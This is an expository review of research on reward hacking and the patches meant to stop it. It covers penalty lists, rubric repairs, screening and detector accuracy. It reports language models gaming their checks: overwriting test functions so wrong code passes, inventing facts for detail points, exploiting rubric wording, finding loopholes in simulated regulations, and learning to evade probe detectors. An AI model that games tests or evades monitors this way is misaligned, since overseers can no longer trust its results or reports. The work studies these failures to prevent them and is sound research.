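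Arbital's alternative is to restrict an AI to approved kinds of strategy instead of trying to exclude every bad one. A whitelist would solve the endless-exploit example, because the designer only has to list the honest program. But it would also exclude good strategies that nobody had foreseen. Dharna and colleagues recount how AlphaGo, a Go-playing system, won a game in 2016 with the help of a move that broke conventions players had learned from childhood. A list of approved moves based on those conventions would have excluded that move.

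### Patches that fit one learner

A designer tests each patch by training with a particular algorithm, and may unknowingly tailor the reward to it. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

Booth and colleagues then tested how well rewards transfer between learners in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal is to avoid being hungry for as many of 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Each reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They tried 5,196 such rewards with Q-learning, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, training ten agents for each reward and setting.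 They also tried 107 rewards with Q-learning and three algorithms that use neural networks.

For each pair of settings or algorithms, they ranked the rewards by true performance under each one and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| What changed | Rewards compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
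| Discount on future rewards | 5,196 | 0.04 to 0.12 |
| Learning rate | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm | 107 | −0.08 to 0.25 |

Which rewards worked best with one learner therefore barely predicted which would work best with another. With one reward, agents averaged a total of roughly 5,000 to 20,000 steps without hunger over training at a discount factor of 0.99, but 87,000 to 102,000 at 0.8. These totals include early training, so they reflect both how quickly an agent learned and how well it eventually behaved. The low correlations show that how well a reward works depends on the learner, but not that the final policies were exploits.

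Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for this task. They tried an average of 4.1 rewards each. Of the 22 who tried several and submitted one that worked in easy layouts, 15 (68%) had earlier tried a reward that did substantially better with at least one of three standard algorithms. So their last revision did not always improve the reward, even by the true measure.

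More seriously, 53% of all 30 participants submitted a reward whose optimal policy was wrong in at least one layout. One gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. The optimal policy for this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though its ranking of the four conditions seems reasonable. Staying there earns 0.3 on most steps, while going for food risks a long, heavily penalized walk back. Most participants (83%) judged how good each condition was by itself, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time.

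The experiment covers one small task, and the researchers shrank the grid after the first 12 participants struggled. But the task had only four numbers to set and a known true objective, which should have made designing a reward easier than usual. Every available algorithm could also learn from the simplest correct reward, 1 point for each step without hunger, yet 97% of participants added other incentives.

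Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards, one that states the task and one that can be adjusted to help training. The designer can then change the training reward for a new algorithm and still judge every policy by the same standard. This keeps a patch that helped one learner from becoming part of the goal, as long as the designer can state the task correctly.

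## What happens when penalties are added as exploits appear in language-model training?

The participants in Booth and colleagues' experiment tried about four rewards each in an hour. Language models can run the patch loop much faster because they can read the rollouts, write the patches and act as detectors. Two experiments from 2026 used language models this way, with very different results. In one, new penalties improved a language model's replies and slowed their later decline. In the other, each loophole led to a new rule, but the policy kept finding more loopholes.

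### Dynalize: penalties on top of a reward model

Baldo and colleagues' method, Dynalize, leaves the reward model unchanged and subtracts penalties from its score. Every five training steps, a large language model reviews 32 rollouts from the previous step, two for each of 16 prompts. It also receives their reward-model scores and whether each score was above or below the average for its prompt. It looks for flaws in the high-scoring rollouts, since training already discourages the low-scoring ones. A proposed penalty must describe a behavior that appears under at least two prompts, and a second check discards it if an existing penalty covers that behavior. Each review adds at most one penalty.

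The detector, a smaller language model, checks every rollout against the whole list of penalties. Each penalty that applies lowers the reward by 0.5. This is a moderate amount, because under the Bradley–Terry formula a response whose reward is 0.5 higher has a 62% chance of being preferred. A penalty leaves the list when no sampled rollout triggers it.

Baldo and colleagues trained a model with and without these penalties on two tasks. In clinical counseling, the reward model had learned from clinical psychologists' preferences, and the outside benchmark was MindEval, which rates simulated conversations with patients from 1 to 6. In creative writing, the benchmark scored short stories from 0 to 100.

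| Task | Reward | Best benchmark score | Benchmark score at step 200 | Late reward-model score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counseling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counseling | With penalties | **3.92** | **3.80** | 0.92 |
| Creative writing | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Creative writing | With penalties | **62.1** | **60.5** | 10.93 |

Without penalties, the reward-model score kept rising while the benchmark scores fell. With penalties, the final policy beat the best checkpoint from the run without them, so stopping that run earlier could not have matched it. The benchmark scores still fell from their peaks with penalties, by 0.12 and 1.6 points, compared with 0.32 and 4.1 without. Some of each drop is probably noise, since a peak is the highest of many measurements.

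The MindEval counseling score averages five ratings, and about half of its late gain came from the one that measures whether replies sound natural and avoid formulaic phrasing. That rating rose from 2.52 to 3.66, while clinical accuracy rose only from 3.54 to 3.73.

The language model that proposed the penalties also played the patients and judged the conversations, which could have favored Dynalize. Baldo and colleagues therefore had two other models rate the same conversations, and the final gaps were 0.52 and 0.70, larger than the original 0.43.

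#### The 20 counseling penalties

The table groups the 20 penalties from the counseling run by theme. The number after each penalty is the training step at which it was added. Bold marks common behaviors that persisted at low rates until the end of the run, so their penalties stayed. Italics mark rarer behaviors that disappeared within a few steps, after which their penalties were removed.

| Theme | Penalized behaviors |
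|---|---|
| Unrequested explanation | Scientific background for a simple activity (25); clinical rationale for a tool (57); lecture about a symptom (102); *how a technique works* (162); *long explanation before a proposal* (177) |
| Questions | Elaborate hypotheticals (15); **several questions at once** (37); a menu of options (97); hedged wording (112) |
| Restatement | Long restatement before a question (30); elaborate paraphrase (117) |
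| Direction of the conversation | **Crediting patients with insights they haven't expressed** (5); comments on the conversation itself (62); unprompted shift to future plans (72) |
| Disclaimers and reassurance | Disclaimer before an observation (87); *reassurance that an exercise is no burden* (167); *reassurance that little is at stake* (182) |
| Style and length | **Filler before a question** (47); *asides between dashes* (152); overly detailed instructions (187) |

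New exploits were still appearing when training ended. The list gained 11 penalties in the first 100 steps and nine in the second 100. The later discoveries seem to have mattered less, because five of the six after step 150 involved behaviors that soon vanished. In creative writing, discovery slowed more clearly, from 11 penalties in the first half to four in the second. The list of active penalties still tended to grow, because the most common exploits never disappeared completely.

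The penalties also overlap. Five of the 20 concern unrequested explanations, and they were added throughout training. This could be the nearest unblocked strategy, with the policy switching to a slightly different kind of explanation after each penalty. It could also mean that the descriptions were too narrow, or that some penalties were removed too early, since an exploit can be absent from a sample only because its penalty is working. In creative writing, a penalty for excessive length was added at step 25, removed, and added again in revised form at step 45.

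Baldo and colleagues then checked replies to 1,000 conversations from outside the training data against all 20 descriptions. Over 90% of replies from the policy without penalties showed at least one of the behaviors, with more than four per reply on average. The policy with penalties averaged fewer than two. Some behaviors may remain partly because of the penalty weight, since an exploit that raises the reward-model score by more than 0.5 still increases the total reward after one penalty.

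Dynalize can act only after an exploit has started to spread. Without penalties, the share of counseling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%. With Dynalize, the share rose in the same way until a penalty explicitly covered that opening. The opening is a problem only when the policy repeats it too often, but a detector that sees a single reply can't measure repetition. The penalty therefore discourages every "Okay" opening, even though occasional use is acceptable.

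Some patterns also spread to the model's reasoning, which the reward model never scored. When the model was trained on creative writing without penalties, the share of reasoning traces that named the online forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%. Almost all the final stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

Baldo and colleagues tested whether longer conversations expose this kind of repetition, since the reward model then sees the policy's earlier replies. They let the policy write up to four replies to a simulated patient. Without penalties, the benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward-model score kept climbing. With penalties, the benchmark score stayed high. Some of the same exploits turned up, including asking several questions at once.

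#### Retraining the reward model

Baldo and colleagues also used the list of exploits to try to repair the reward model itself. They built about 15,000 new preference pairs from training rollouts and added them to the original 30,000 or so. In each new pair, the rejected response triggered at least one penalty, while the preferred response triggered none and scored in the top quarter under the original reward model.

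They then trained a policy on the new reward model alone and saw the same decline. Dynalize again did better than the reward model alone and found 15 penalties, most of them different from the first set. One was for excessive brevity, such as ending a conversation with a single word. The original list contained many penalties for long-windedness, so the new data may have pushed the reward model too far toward brevity. About six of the 15 resembled old penalties, including those for asking several questions at once and for long restatements, so the data had not fully removed even the listed faults.

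The two reward models predicted preferences in the test set almost equally well (78.48% and 78.61% accuracy), so this standard check did little to reveal the problem. A test set of ordinary responses contains few of the unusual ones that a policy finds by optimizing against the score.

The way the researchers chose preferred responses may also have preserved other faults, because a response that scored highly and triggered no listed penalty could still contain an exploit that nobody had listed. One round of corrective data was not enough in this experiment, but a different selection method or several rounds might do better.

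Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that they trained on one task at a time, that the method can't prevent an exploit before it appears, and that checking every rollout takes extra computation. They compared Dynalize with the reward model alone, not with a fixed list of penalties from the start, so their main results show that the penalties helped but not how much of the benefit came from adding them during training. The runs lasted only 200 steps, and Dynalize was still adding penalties at step 187.

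### SocioHack: a new rule for every loophole

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, enforced their patches much more strictly. Their test environment, SocioHack, consists of 72 simulated rule systems in areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration. Thirty-two reconstruct real regulations as they stood before officials closed known loopholes, 20 contain loopholes that the researchers planted, and the other 20 move those planted loopholes to fictional worlds.

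In each round, the policy reads the rules, the scoring system and the patches so far, and writes several plans. A second language model simulates each plan by translating it into actions from a fixed set, working out their effects from written instructions, and calculating a score. A written patch is then added for each successful loophole and applies from the next round on.

The reward for a plan is

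$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if it violates a patch or is malformed,}\\ 0.5 + q & \text{if it complies but does not beat the best score so far,}\\ 1 + q & \text{if it complies and sets a new best score,} \end{cases}$$

where $q$ is between 0 and 1 and depends on how the plan's score ranks among the compliant plans in its group. A compliant plan earns at least 0.5 and a violating one earns nothing, so the patches act as a feasibility-first filter. But all violating plans earn the same, so the reward gives no credit for coming close to compliance, as Deb's third rule would.

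#### Finding historical loopholes

In the main experiment, each environment had ten rounds of six plans. The policies were told only to earn a high score, but across the 32 real regulations they found loopholes that matched 61.25% of the amendments officials later made.

Training was responsible for only part of this. When Liu and colleagues sampled 60 plans from the untrained model without any patches, the plans matched 53.75% of the amendments. On the fictional environments, sampling did better than training (60.6% against 52.1%). The model could evidently produce many of these loopholes before training began.

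The historical amendments identify requirements that were missing at the start. After ten rounds, the loop had found loopholes corresponding to about three-fifths of these amendments. The amendments probably don't cover every missing requirement, since 12.8% of the distinct strategies that training found matched none of them, though some of these strategies may not be workable loopholes.

#### Heavier penalties

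Liu and colleagues also multiplied the penalties already in each scoring system, such as points lost when a platform suspends an account, by factors from 0 to 20. Heavier penalties delayed the first successful loophole, but the share of historical amendments that the policies matched barely changed. Even with penalties at 20 times their original level, the policies found most of the known loopholes.

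This test did not vary the patches, and violating one always earned zero. It shows that increasing the penalties for listed harms does little against a plan that avoids those harms, since the plan's total penalty is zero even when multiplied by 20.

A penalty for drifting from the starting model did not help much either. On three environments, training matched 70% of the amendments on average without this penalty, and between 67% and 73% with five different strengths of it. However, a policy has little time to drift in only ten rounds. The most effective setting, less random sampling from the model, reduced the figure to 57%, but it did so by making the search less varied.

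#### Runs of 100 rounds

The researchers extended training to 100 rounds on five of the real regulations.

| Environment | Distinct loopholes | Patches | Round with the best score | Plans passing in the last round | Amendments matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government procurement | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% | 80% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% | 70% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% | 30% |
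| Pharmaceutical patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% | 70% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% | 80% |

Loopholes kept accumulating until the end, but the best scores came much earlier, so the later loopholes earned less. According to Liu and colleagues, later plans often used the same underlying mechanism as earlier ones but followed the wording of the patches more closely. Many patches blocked the visible form of a loophole but left its cause in place. The 65 loopholes in the airline environment may therefore come from far fewer mechanisms.

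The lists of patches grew long but remained incomplete. After 100 rounds, the airline run had produced 54 patches, but 30% of the historical amendments still had no match among them. Strict enforcement couldn't make up for the missing patches, because the filter could reject only plans that violated a patch already on the list.

In four environments, no plan in the last round passed the filter. Every plan earned zero, so each plan's advantage over the group average was also zero, and the policy could learn nothing from that round. The death penalty in evolutionary computation fails in the same way when a population contains no feasible candidates. These runs ended with a policy that couldn't satisfy its growing list of rules, rather than with the intended behavior or a stable exploit.

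#### How far the simulation can be trusted

A policy could have earned high scores by exploiting errors in the simulator instead of gaps in the rules. Liu and colleagues tested this by showing the policy model pairs of plans and asking which would score higher. It was right 53.7% of the time, little better than chance, so it could not reliably predict how the simulator would rank plans. Human reviewers also accepted the simulator's interpretation of a plan in 89.8% of their judgments. The language model that matched loopholes to amendments agreed with human reviewers in 93 of 100 cases.

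The environments are still much simpler than real institutions, and the long runs cover only five environments. Language models wrote the patches, and Liu and colleagues did not test human experts, formal verification of the rules or monitoring after deployment. They caution that their negative results apply only to the defenses they tried.

### Why did one loop help and the other keep failing?

The base rewards were very different. Baldo and colleagues started from a reward model trained on human preferences, which already favored much of what makes a reply good. In counseling, the penalties lowered that model's score only from 1.00 to 0.92, so the policy could give up many exploits and lose little reward. SocioHack rewards outcomes such as money saved and mostly leaves the purpose of the regulation out of the score, so a plan that respects that purpose may score much lower than the best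 remaining loophole. SocioHack also gives an extra half point for beating the best score so far, which encourages the policy to keep looking for better loopholes.

Dynalize penalties also cover more than SocioHack patches. Each Dynalize penalty describes a behavior that appeared under several prompts, and it applies to every prompt in the task. A SocioHack patch targets one successful plan in one environment and often blocks only the plan's visible form, which lets many variants get past it.

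The experiments also differed greatly in how much they trained between patches. Dynalize generated 2,560 rollouts between proposals, while SocioHack generated six plans per round, so Dynalize's policy had far more opportunity to learn from each version of its reward. But SocioHack's long runs had up to 100 rounds, compared with about 40 proposal steps in Dynalize. Unlike the basic loop, neither experiment waited for the policy to settle before adding the next patch.

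Much of the contrast comes from how the researchers measured success. Baldo and colleagues measured the quality of the replies, so their method could succeed while exploits persisted. Liu and colleagues counted the loopholes found during training, so every new one was a failure. By that standard, Dynalize also failed to finish, since it was still adding penalties near the end. SocioHack did not separately measure how well a plan served the regulation's purpose, so it can't show whether patching improved the average plan.

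Both experiments are consistent with repeated patching reducing the damage from exploits without covering every exploit. They differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most. Experiments with written grading criteria come closer to separating the causes.

### Revising written criteria

A *rubric* is a list of criteria for one prompt, usually with points for each criterion. A language model checks which criteria a response meets, and the total score becomes the reward. Designers can patch a rubric by rewriting a criterion or adding one.

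#### A careful judge and an incomplete rubric

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a rubric can fail. The judge may award points for criteria that a response doesn't meet, which is a failure of enforcement, or it may apply the rubric correctly while the rubric omits something important.

To measure the first problem, they took the criteria that a policy had just begun to satisfy according to its training judge and calculated the share that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. With a weak judge on medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training, while with a strong judge it stayed between 15% and 21%. Better enforcement therefore reduced this kind of exploit considerably but didn't eliminate it.

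The second problem remained. With the rubrics, the panel chose the responses of the policy trained with the strong judge over the original model's on 85.8% of medical prompts, but without the rubrics, the same panel of models chose the original model's responses on 78.4%. Training had raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

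The weighting of the rubrics may explain this. Criteria that reward a response for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that check for errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. A policy could gain points by adding material, and its responses did become longer and contain more incorrect claims. The evidence is correlational, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test revised rubrics. They name targeted negative criteria and updates during training as natural next steps.

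#### Repairing criteria during training

*CARE* (Li, Song et al., 2026) tested updating a reward rubric as exploits appear. For each prompt, it compares the policy's highest-scoring response with a reference answer that a stronger model, GPT-4.1, wrote in advance. A judge decides whether the policy has met each criterion in substance or only exploited its wording. If the judge finds an exploit, it rewrites the criterion or adds a new one that reduces the whole reward to zero when violated. Otherwise, it looks for the most important difference in quality between the two answers and makes the rubric more demanding.

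In one case, a user requested the script of a sports broadcast, and the rubric required only that the response be a script. The policy returned Python code. The revised rubric required a broadcast script, which ruled out code without penalizing legitimate answers.

Li and colleagues trained a small language model for 300 steps and tracked how often another model preferred its responses to the reference answers.

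| Changes to the rubric during training | Win rate against the reference answers |
|---|---|
| None | Peaks around step 100, then falls |
| None, but two general criteria against exploits from the start | Falls after about step 220 |
| Repairs after exploits | Fairly stable, but levels off |
| More demanding criteria | Rises quickly, peaks around step 200, then falls |
| Both kinds of change | Still rising late in training, reaching 47% |

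This experiment includes the comparison with fixed criteria that Baldo and colleagues left out. General warnings against exploits delayed the decline, while repairs made during training prevented a clear decline over the period tested. But repairs alone did not keep improving the model. The best results required new information about what a good response contains as well as what to forbid.

The repairs also depended heavily on the reference answers. Human reviewers agreed with 99.1% of the judge's decisions about exploits when it could compare the response with a reference, but with only 67.1% when it couldn't. Patching with a poor detector can be worse than not patching, at least on some benchmarks. On InfoBench, a test of following instructions, models trained with repairs made without references scored 77.4, compared with 81.2 for models whose rubric never changed. With references, repairs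 alone raised the score to 82.9.

This result supports Wang and colleagues' warning that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other and end up with the same blind spots. A reference answer gives the evaluator something outside that loop to compare with, and supplies some of the missing knowledge about the intended behavior. Designers may not have such a reference if the policy is already as capable as the best available model.

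Giving zero reward for violating a repaired criterion worked better than averaging that criterion with the others, but it also does more damage if the criterion is wrong. There were few repairs per prompt because, with about 9,000 prompts and 96 per step, each prompt appeared only about three times in 300 steps. The steady improvement therefore doesn't show what would happen after dozens of repairs to the same rubric.

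#### Finding exploits before training

*RubricArmor* (2026) notes that rubrics updated during training adapt only to behaviors the policy has already produced. It therefore simulates exploits and repairs the rubric before training begins.

*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does the same as part of a system that writes its own training tasks. For each task, a language model writes a deliberately useless answer that meets as many of the rubric's criteria as possible. The same model writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric. If the honest answer doesn't score at least 0.20 higher than the useless one, the system tries to repair the rubric.

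A new positive criterion must apply to the honest answer but not to the exploit, and a new negative criterion must do the reverse. The system then attacks the revised rubric and accepts the revision only if the new exploit has a smaller score advantage over the honest answer than the old one did. These checks guard against patches that penalize good work, but only for the one honest answer they use.

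Dai and colleagues sorted 12,147 exploits from this process. In about a third, the answer contained false or harmful content that no criterion penalized, which suggests that requirements were missing. Another third relied on a loose reading of a criterion, which clearer wording might prevent.

Dai and colleagues want each repair to improve the rubric but don't require a rubric that no attack can beat. If the attacking model still beats a revised rubric, it has found a new loophole, and the next round of repair starts from that exploit.

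The system allows at most two rounds of repair and then uses the task for training, even if an attack can still succeed. On medical tasks with rubrics written by physicians, the full method scored 10.9 points higher than training on unrepaired tasks for a 9-billion-parameter model, and 12.4 points higher for a 27-billion-parameter model. Most of this gain came from other parts of the system, such as adapting the tasks to the model's weaknesses. Adding the attacks and repairs to those parts raised the smaller model's score by 2.7 points.

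## For a known exploit in a language model, does the form of the correction matter?

Once designers have found an exploit and built a detector for it, the remaining step is to enforce the correction. They can do this in several ways when training a language model, and most resemble a method from evolutionary computation.

| Evolutionary method | Similar choice in training |
|---|---|
| Static penalty | Subtract a fixed amount from the reward of each flagged rollout |
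| Death penalty | Leave flagged rollouts out of the update (*screening*) |
| Adaptive penalty | Raise the penalty weight while violations exceed a stated level, and lower it when they fall below |
| Feasibility-first rule | Reward performance on the task only if there is no violation |
| Pareto dominance | Compare rollouts on task score and violation separately |

The analogy with evolutionary algorithms is limited, because they can delete an infeasible candidate so that it has no offspring. A language model has no separate candidates to delete, since the same network produces both the exploits and the honest answers. Dropping a rollout from the update does nothing to make the network less likely to produce it again. Evolutionary benchmarks also calculate each violation exactly, whereas an exploit detector usually outputs yes or no and is sometimes wrong.

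Group comparison also changes the effect of a correction. Suppose a coding task gives 3 points for a correct solution and another 0.5 for code that compiles. An exploit makes a wrong solution look correct, so it also earns 3.5. The table shows the advantage of each rollout in a group of 16, assuming a perfect detector.

| Correction | 3 correct solutions | 5 exploits | 8 honest failures |
|---|---|---|---|
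| None | +1.50 | +1.50 | −1.50 |
| Screening | +2.18 | 0 | −0.82 |
| Penalty of 3 | +2.44 | −0.56 | −0.56 |
| Penalty of 6 | +3.38 | −2.63 | +0.38 |

Screening stops rewarding the exploits but doesn't discourage them, and it still discourages honest failures. This makes it weaker than a death penalty, which always ranks an infeasible candidate last. A penalty of 3 makes an exploit exactly as bad as an honest failure, while a penalty of 6 makes an exploit much worse but lowers the group average so much that training starts to reinforce honest failures.

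### Penalties, screening and inoculation prompting

In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) tested several corrections on Qwen3-4B, a small language model, using the same rewards as in the example. The environment had a deliberate flaw that let the model's answer replace the function that ran the tests. Before training, the model did this or tried to in 0.09% of responses. In every run without a correction, the model discovered the exploit within about 100 steps. The trained models used it in 79% of their responses to test problems, and in another 14% they solved the problem but still replaced the tests.

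The researchers compared a penalty of 3 points with screening and with *inoculation prompting*, which has no close evolutionary counterpart. In inoculation prompting, the designer trains the model with an instruction that encourages the exploit, then removes the instruction after training. The designer hopes the model will learn to use the exploit only when asked.

With a perfect detector, the penalty kept the exploit rate at about 0% and screening kept it at 0.9%. Both methods produced models that programmed better than those trained in an environment without the flaw, which surprised the researchers. The difference between the two methods grew with imperfect detectors. Penalties triggered by a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, stopped the exploit in all three runs, while screening rollouts with the probe stopped it in only two of three. When the detector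 was a language model, screening failed in two of three runs.

Across all five detectors, 4 of 15 screening runs ended with exploit rates above 20%, compared with 1 of 15 penalty runs. With so few runs, chance could easily produce a difference of this size. At equal detector accuracy, though, models trained with screening solved about 2.3 percentage points more problems than models trained with penalties.

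Inoculation prompting gave the least consistent results. Without the instruction, some models rarely used the exploit, while others used it almost every time. The instruction that protected best also reduced coding performance most. *Countdown-Code* (2026) similarly found that penalties preserved more of a model's real ability than inoculation prompting, although the prompts suppressed the exploit faster.

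#### Why a perfect detector can fail

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), a later and larger study by the same researchers, used ten runs per setting and twice as many training steps. Screening with a perfect detector removed every exploit from the updates but still failed in four of ten runs.

The definition of the exploit explains this result. A rollout counted as an exploit only if it replaced the tests, passed its own version, and failed the real tests. Rollouts that replaced the tests but also solved the problem therefore went undetected and earned full reward. Training on them reinforced the habit of replacing tests, which carried over to problems the model couldn't solve. A penalty leaves the same gap in the definition, but it discourages the habit by lowering the average reward for replacing tests.

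#### The size of the penalty

Wong and colleagues also varied the penalty from half to twice the reward for a correct solution. Light penalties did not stop the exploit at all. At the heaviest setting, with a penalty proportional to the detector's score, 40% of runs ended with a model that gave almost no correct answers. Deb's welded-beam experiments also went wrong when the penalty was very light or very heavy.

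*RLVP* (2026) tested the extreme case of a penalty with no reward for completing the task. Success fell to zero in every run, because an agent that does nothing avoids every penalty. With only the task reward, agents completed tasks but committed many violations. The paper recommends keeping the task reward as the main incentive and pairing each penalty with credit for the correct behavior, since a penalty specifies only what to avoid.

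### How accurate does the detector have to be?

The rewards in the coding task make it possible to calculate when an exploit stops paying. Let $\rho$ be the share of exploits that the detector catches, $f$ the share of honest rollouts that it flags by mistake, $s$ the share of honest attempts that succeed, and $\lambda$ the penalty. The expected rewards are

$$\text{exploit: } 3.5 - \rho\lambda, \qquad \text{honest attempt: } 0.5 + 3s - f\lambda .$$

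Honest work pays better when

$$\lambda > \frac{3(1-s)}{\rho - f}.$$

The table assumes the detector is equally accurate on exploits and honest work. The two reward columns use a penalty of 3 and a 35% success rate, roughly the rate when the exploit began to spread in Wong and colleagues' runs.

| Accuracy | Reward for exploit | Reward for honest attempt | Penalty needed at 35% success | Penalty needed at 0% success |
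|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 1.55 | 1.95 | 3 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 1.25 | 2.44 | 3.75 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 0.65 | 4.88 | 7.5 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 0.05 | None works | None works |

With a detector that is 90% accurate, a penalty of 3 is enough on average, but not on a problem the model can't solve, where an exploit earns 0.8 and an honest attempt earns 0.2. This helps explain the one penalty run that failed in *Steering RL Training*, which used a simulated detector with that accuracy. Around step 50, a few exploits got past the detector and received full reward. This raised the average reward for exploits above the average for all rollouts, and the exploit then spread. The researchers calculated that a penalty of 4 would probably have prevented this, though it would also have penalized honest work more heavily.

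However, the formula doesn't predict every result. It implies that exploits should be worthwhile at 70% accuracy, but none of the three penalty runs at that level ended above 20%. The exploit was very rare at first, so early penalties may have kept it from spreading before the policy could benefit from the detector's mistakes. The larger study, which used more runs and longer training, did find that more accurate simulated detectors led to less hacking and better performance.

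The formula also suggests that raising the initial success rate could reduce exploitation without any change to the detector. Wong and colleagues raised that rate from 20% to 49% by replacing some of the training problems with easier ones. This change alone, with no detector, cut the share of runs that adopted the exploit from 100% to 60%. Doubling the length of training barely changed the result, so the easier problems did not merely delay the exploit.

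#### Accuracy before training can mislead

In the larger study, most runs still adopted the exploit when a probe or a language model set the penalty. Real detectors did worse than simulated ones of similar accuracy because a policy can learn to evade a detector whose errors are consistent. This risk was greater for probes that set a penalty than for probes that only screened, so Wong and colleagues recommend screening with probes, the opposite of what the first experiments suggested.

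The two studies also differed in that the earlier probe was trained on examples of the exploit itself, and the later one on examples of deception in unrelated tasks. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on exploits from their own environment, penalties suppressed the exploit again. In these experiments, what the probe was trained on mattered at least as much as whether it triggered a penalty or screening.

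Four language models that performed similarly as detectors before training also gave different results during training. More capable detectors generally led to less hacking. The policy trained with the strongest detector, GLM 5.1, solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for the policy trained with Qwen3 235B.

### What do false positives cost?

Exploits are rare at the start of training, so most of what even a fairly accurate detector flags is honest work. Wong and colleagues tested one of their probes at three thresholds. The table applies their results to 10,000 rollouts containing either 10 or 2,000 exploits.

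| Threshold | Exploits caught | Honest rollouts flagged | Correct flags, 10 exploits | Correct flags, 2,000 exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 13% | 0.8% | 1 of 81 | 260 of 324 |
| Medium | 51% | 9.6% | 5 of 964 | 1,020 of 1,788 |
| Lenient | 88% | 39.7% | 9 of 3,975 | 1,760 of 4,936 |

At the medium threshold, the designer penalizes 959 honest rollouts to catch five exploits. A correct solution that is falsely flagged loses 3 points and looks like a failure. If false flags are random, correct and incorrect solutions lose the same amount on average, so the flags add noise but don't change which behavior earns more. But if the detector tends to flag a harmless feature, such as long comments, training discourages that feature too.

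A false flag can strongly affect training when rollouts are compared within a group. The training method in these experiments divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all 16 rollouts in a group are honest failures with the same reward, and the detector wrongly flags one. That rollout's advantage is about −3.9 whether the penalty is 0.1 or 10, because the flag is the only difference in the group. A smaller penalty therefore does not reduce the effect of false flags on problems the model never solves. If errors are independent, about 80% of groups of 16 honest rollouts contain at least one false flag at the medium threshold.

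Screening avoids this problem because a false flag only removes a rollout from the update. These removals reduce the training data, and the loss can become serious. In one screening run in *Steering RL Training*, the detector flagged more than half of all rollouts. The few exploits it missed then made up most of the remaining rollouts, and the policy learned the exploit.

Even so, Wong and colleagues recommend lenient thresholds, and the results from their second environment suggest why. The model answered medical questions in which the patient suggested a diagnosis, and it earned half a point for agreeing with a wrong one. The improved probe method combined screening with easier questions and a lenient threshold. The probe caught 75% of exploits on test data but also flagged 48% of honest answers. The exploit rate still fell by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without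 the flaw, while medical performance fell by only 1.2 points.

#### Correcting the score itself

In the third environment, the model wrote short biographies and earned points for correctness, detail and quality. The flaw was that detail counted double, so the model learned to invent facts. The table gives average scores between 0 and 1.

| Training | Detail | Correctness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
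| Detail counts double | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Same, with penalties from the best language-model detector | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Detail counts once | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |

The penalties cut the exploit rate by 86.2 points, but correctness remained well below what the model achieved when the researchers corrected the weight, so penalizing the exploit was a poor substitute for correcting the score. A designer can correct the score only after tracing the exploit to its cause, which is harder when the score comes from a large reward model. The best probe method reduced the exploit rate by only 9 points, because the probe caught about 30% of the exploits that emerged during training, compared with 68% on test data. In this environment, screening did slightly worse than a penalty.

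Reports of the project's success have become more cautious. The ICLR 2026 version, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, covers the coding and medical environments and reports that the best methods matched training without the flaw and did not significantly increase hacking. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version reports that hacking fell from 70–100% to 0% with the improved methods. The later text claims a return to the original exploit rate only for some methods, and adds that none eliminated hacking without affecting performance. All these experiments used one small model and exploits that the researchers could label exactly.

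### Does an adaptive weight do better than a fixed one?

Researchers have tried using Lagrange multipliers to adjust the penalty weight in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a language model against a reward model.

An early version constrained the proxy itself instead of a particular exploit. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. They used two automatic scores, one for how closely the wording matched the real reply and one for how well it matched the reply's purpose, such as asking or informing. As training raised either score, a separate measure of quality first improved and then declined.

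The researchers estimated where the decline began and made those levels the targets. They then trained the policy to stay as close as possible to the starting model while adaptive multipliers held each score at its target. This method produced better replies than fixed weights when each approach had ten initial runs for tuning. It was also more stable when they trained three times as long. A fixed penalty for missing the same targets did worse too, but its objective didn't include staying close to the starting model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adapting the weights.

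The advantage depended on good targets, and setting them 10% too low or too high reduced quality. The multipliers could also become unstable, so the researchers had to limit their range. Although nobody had to name an exploit, finding the targets required repeated access to the separate quality measure, which stood in for human judgment. The method therefore needs a measurement of the true objective instead of a list of exploits, and that measurement may be just as hard to obtain.

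#### Safe RLHF and later methods

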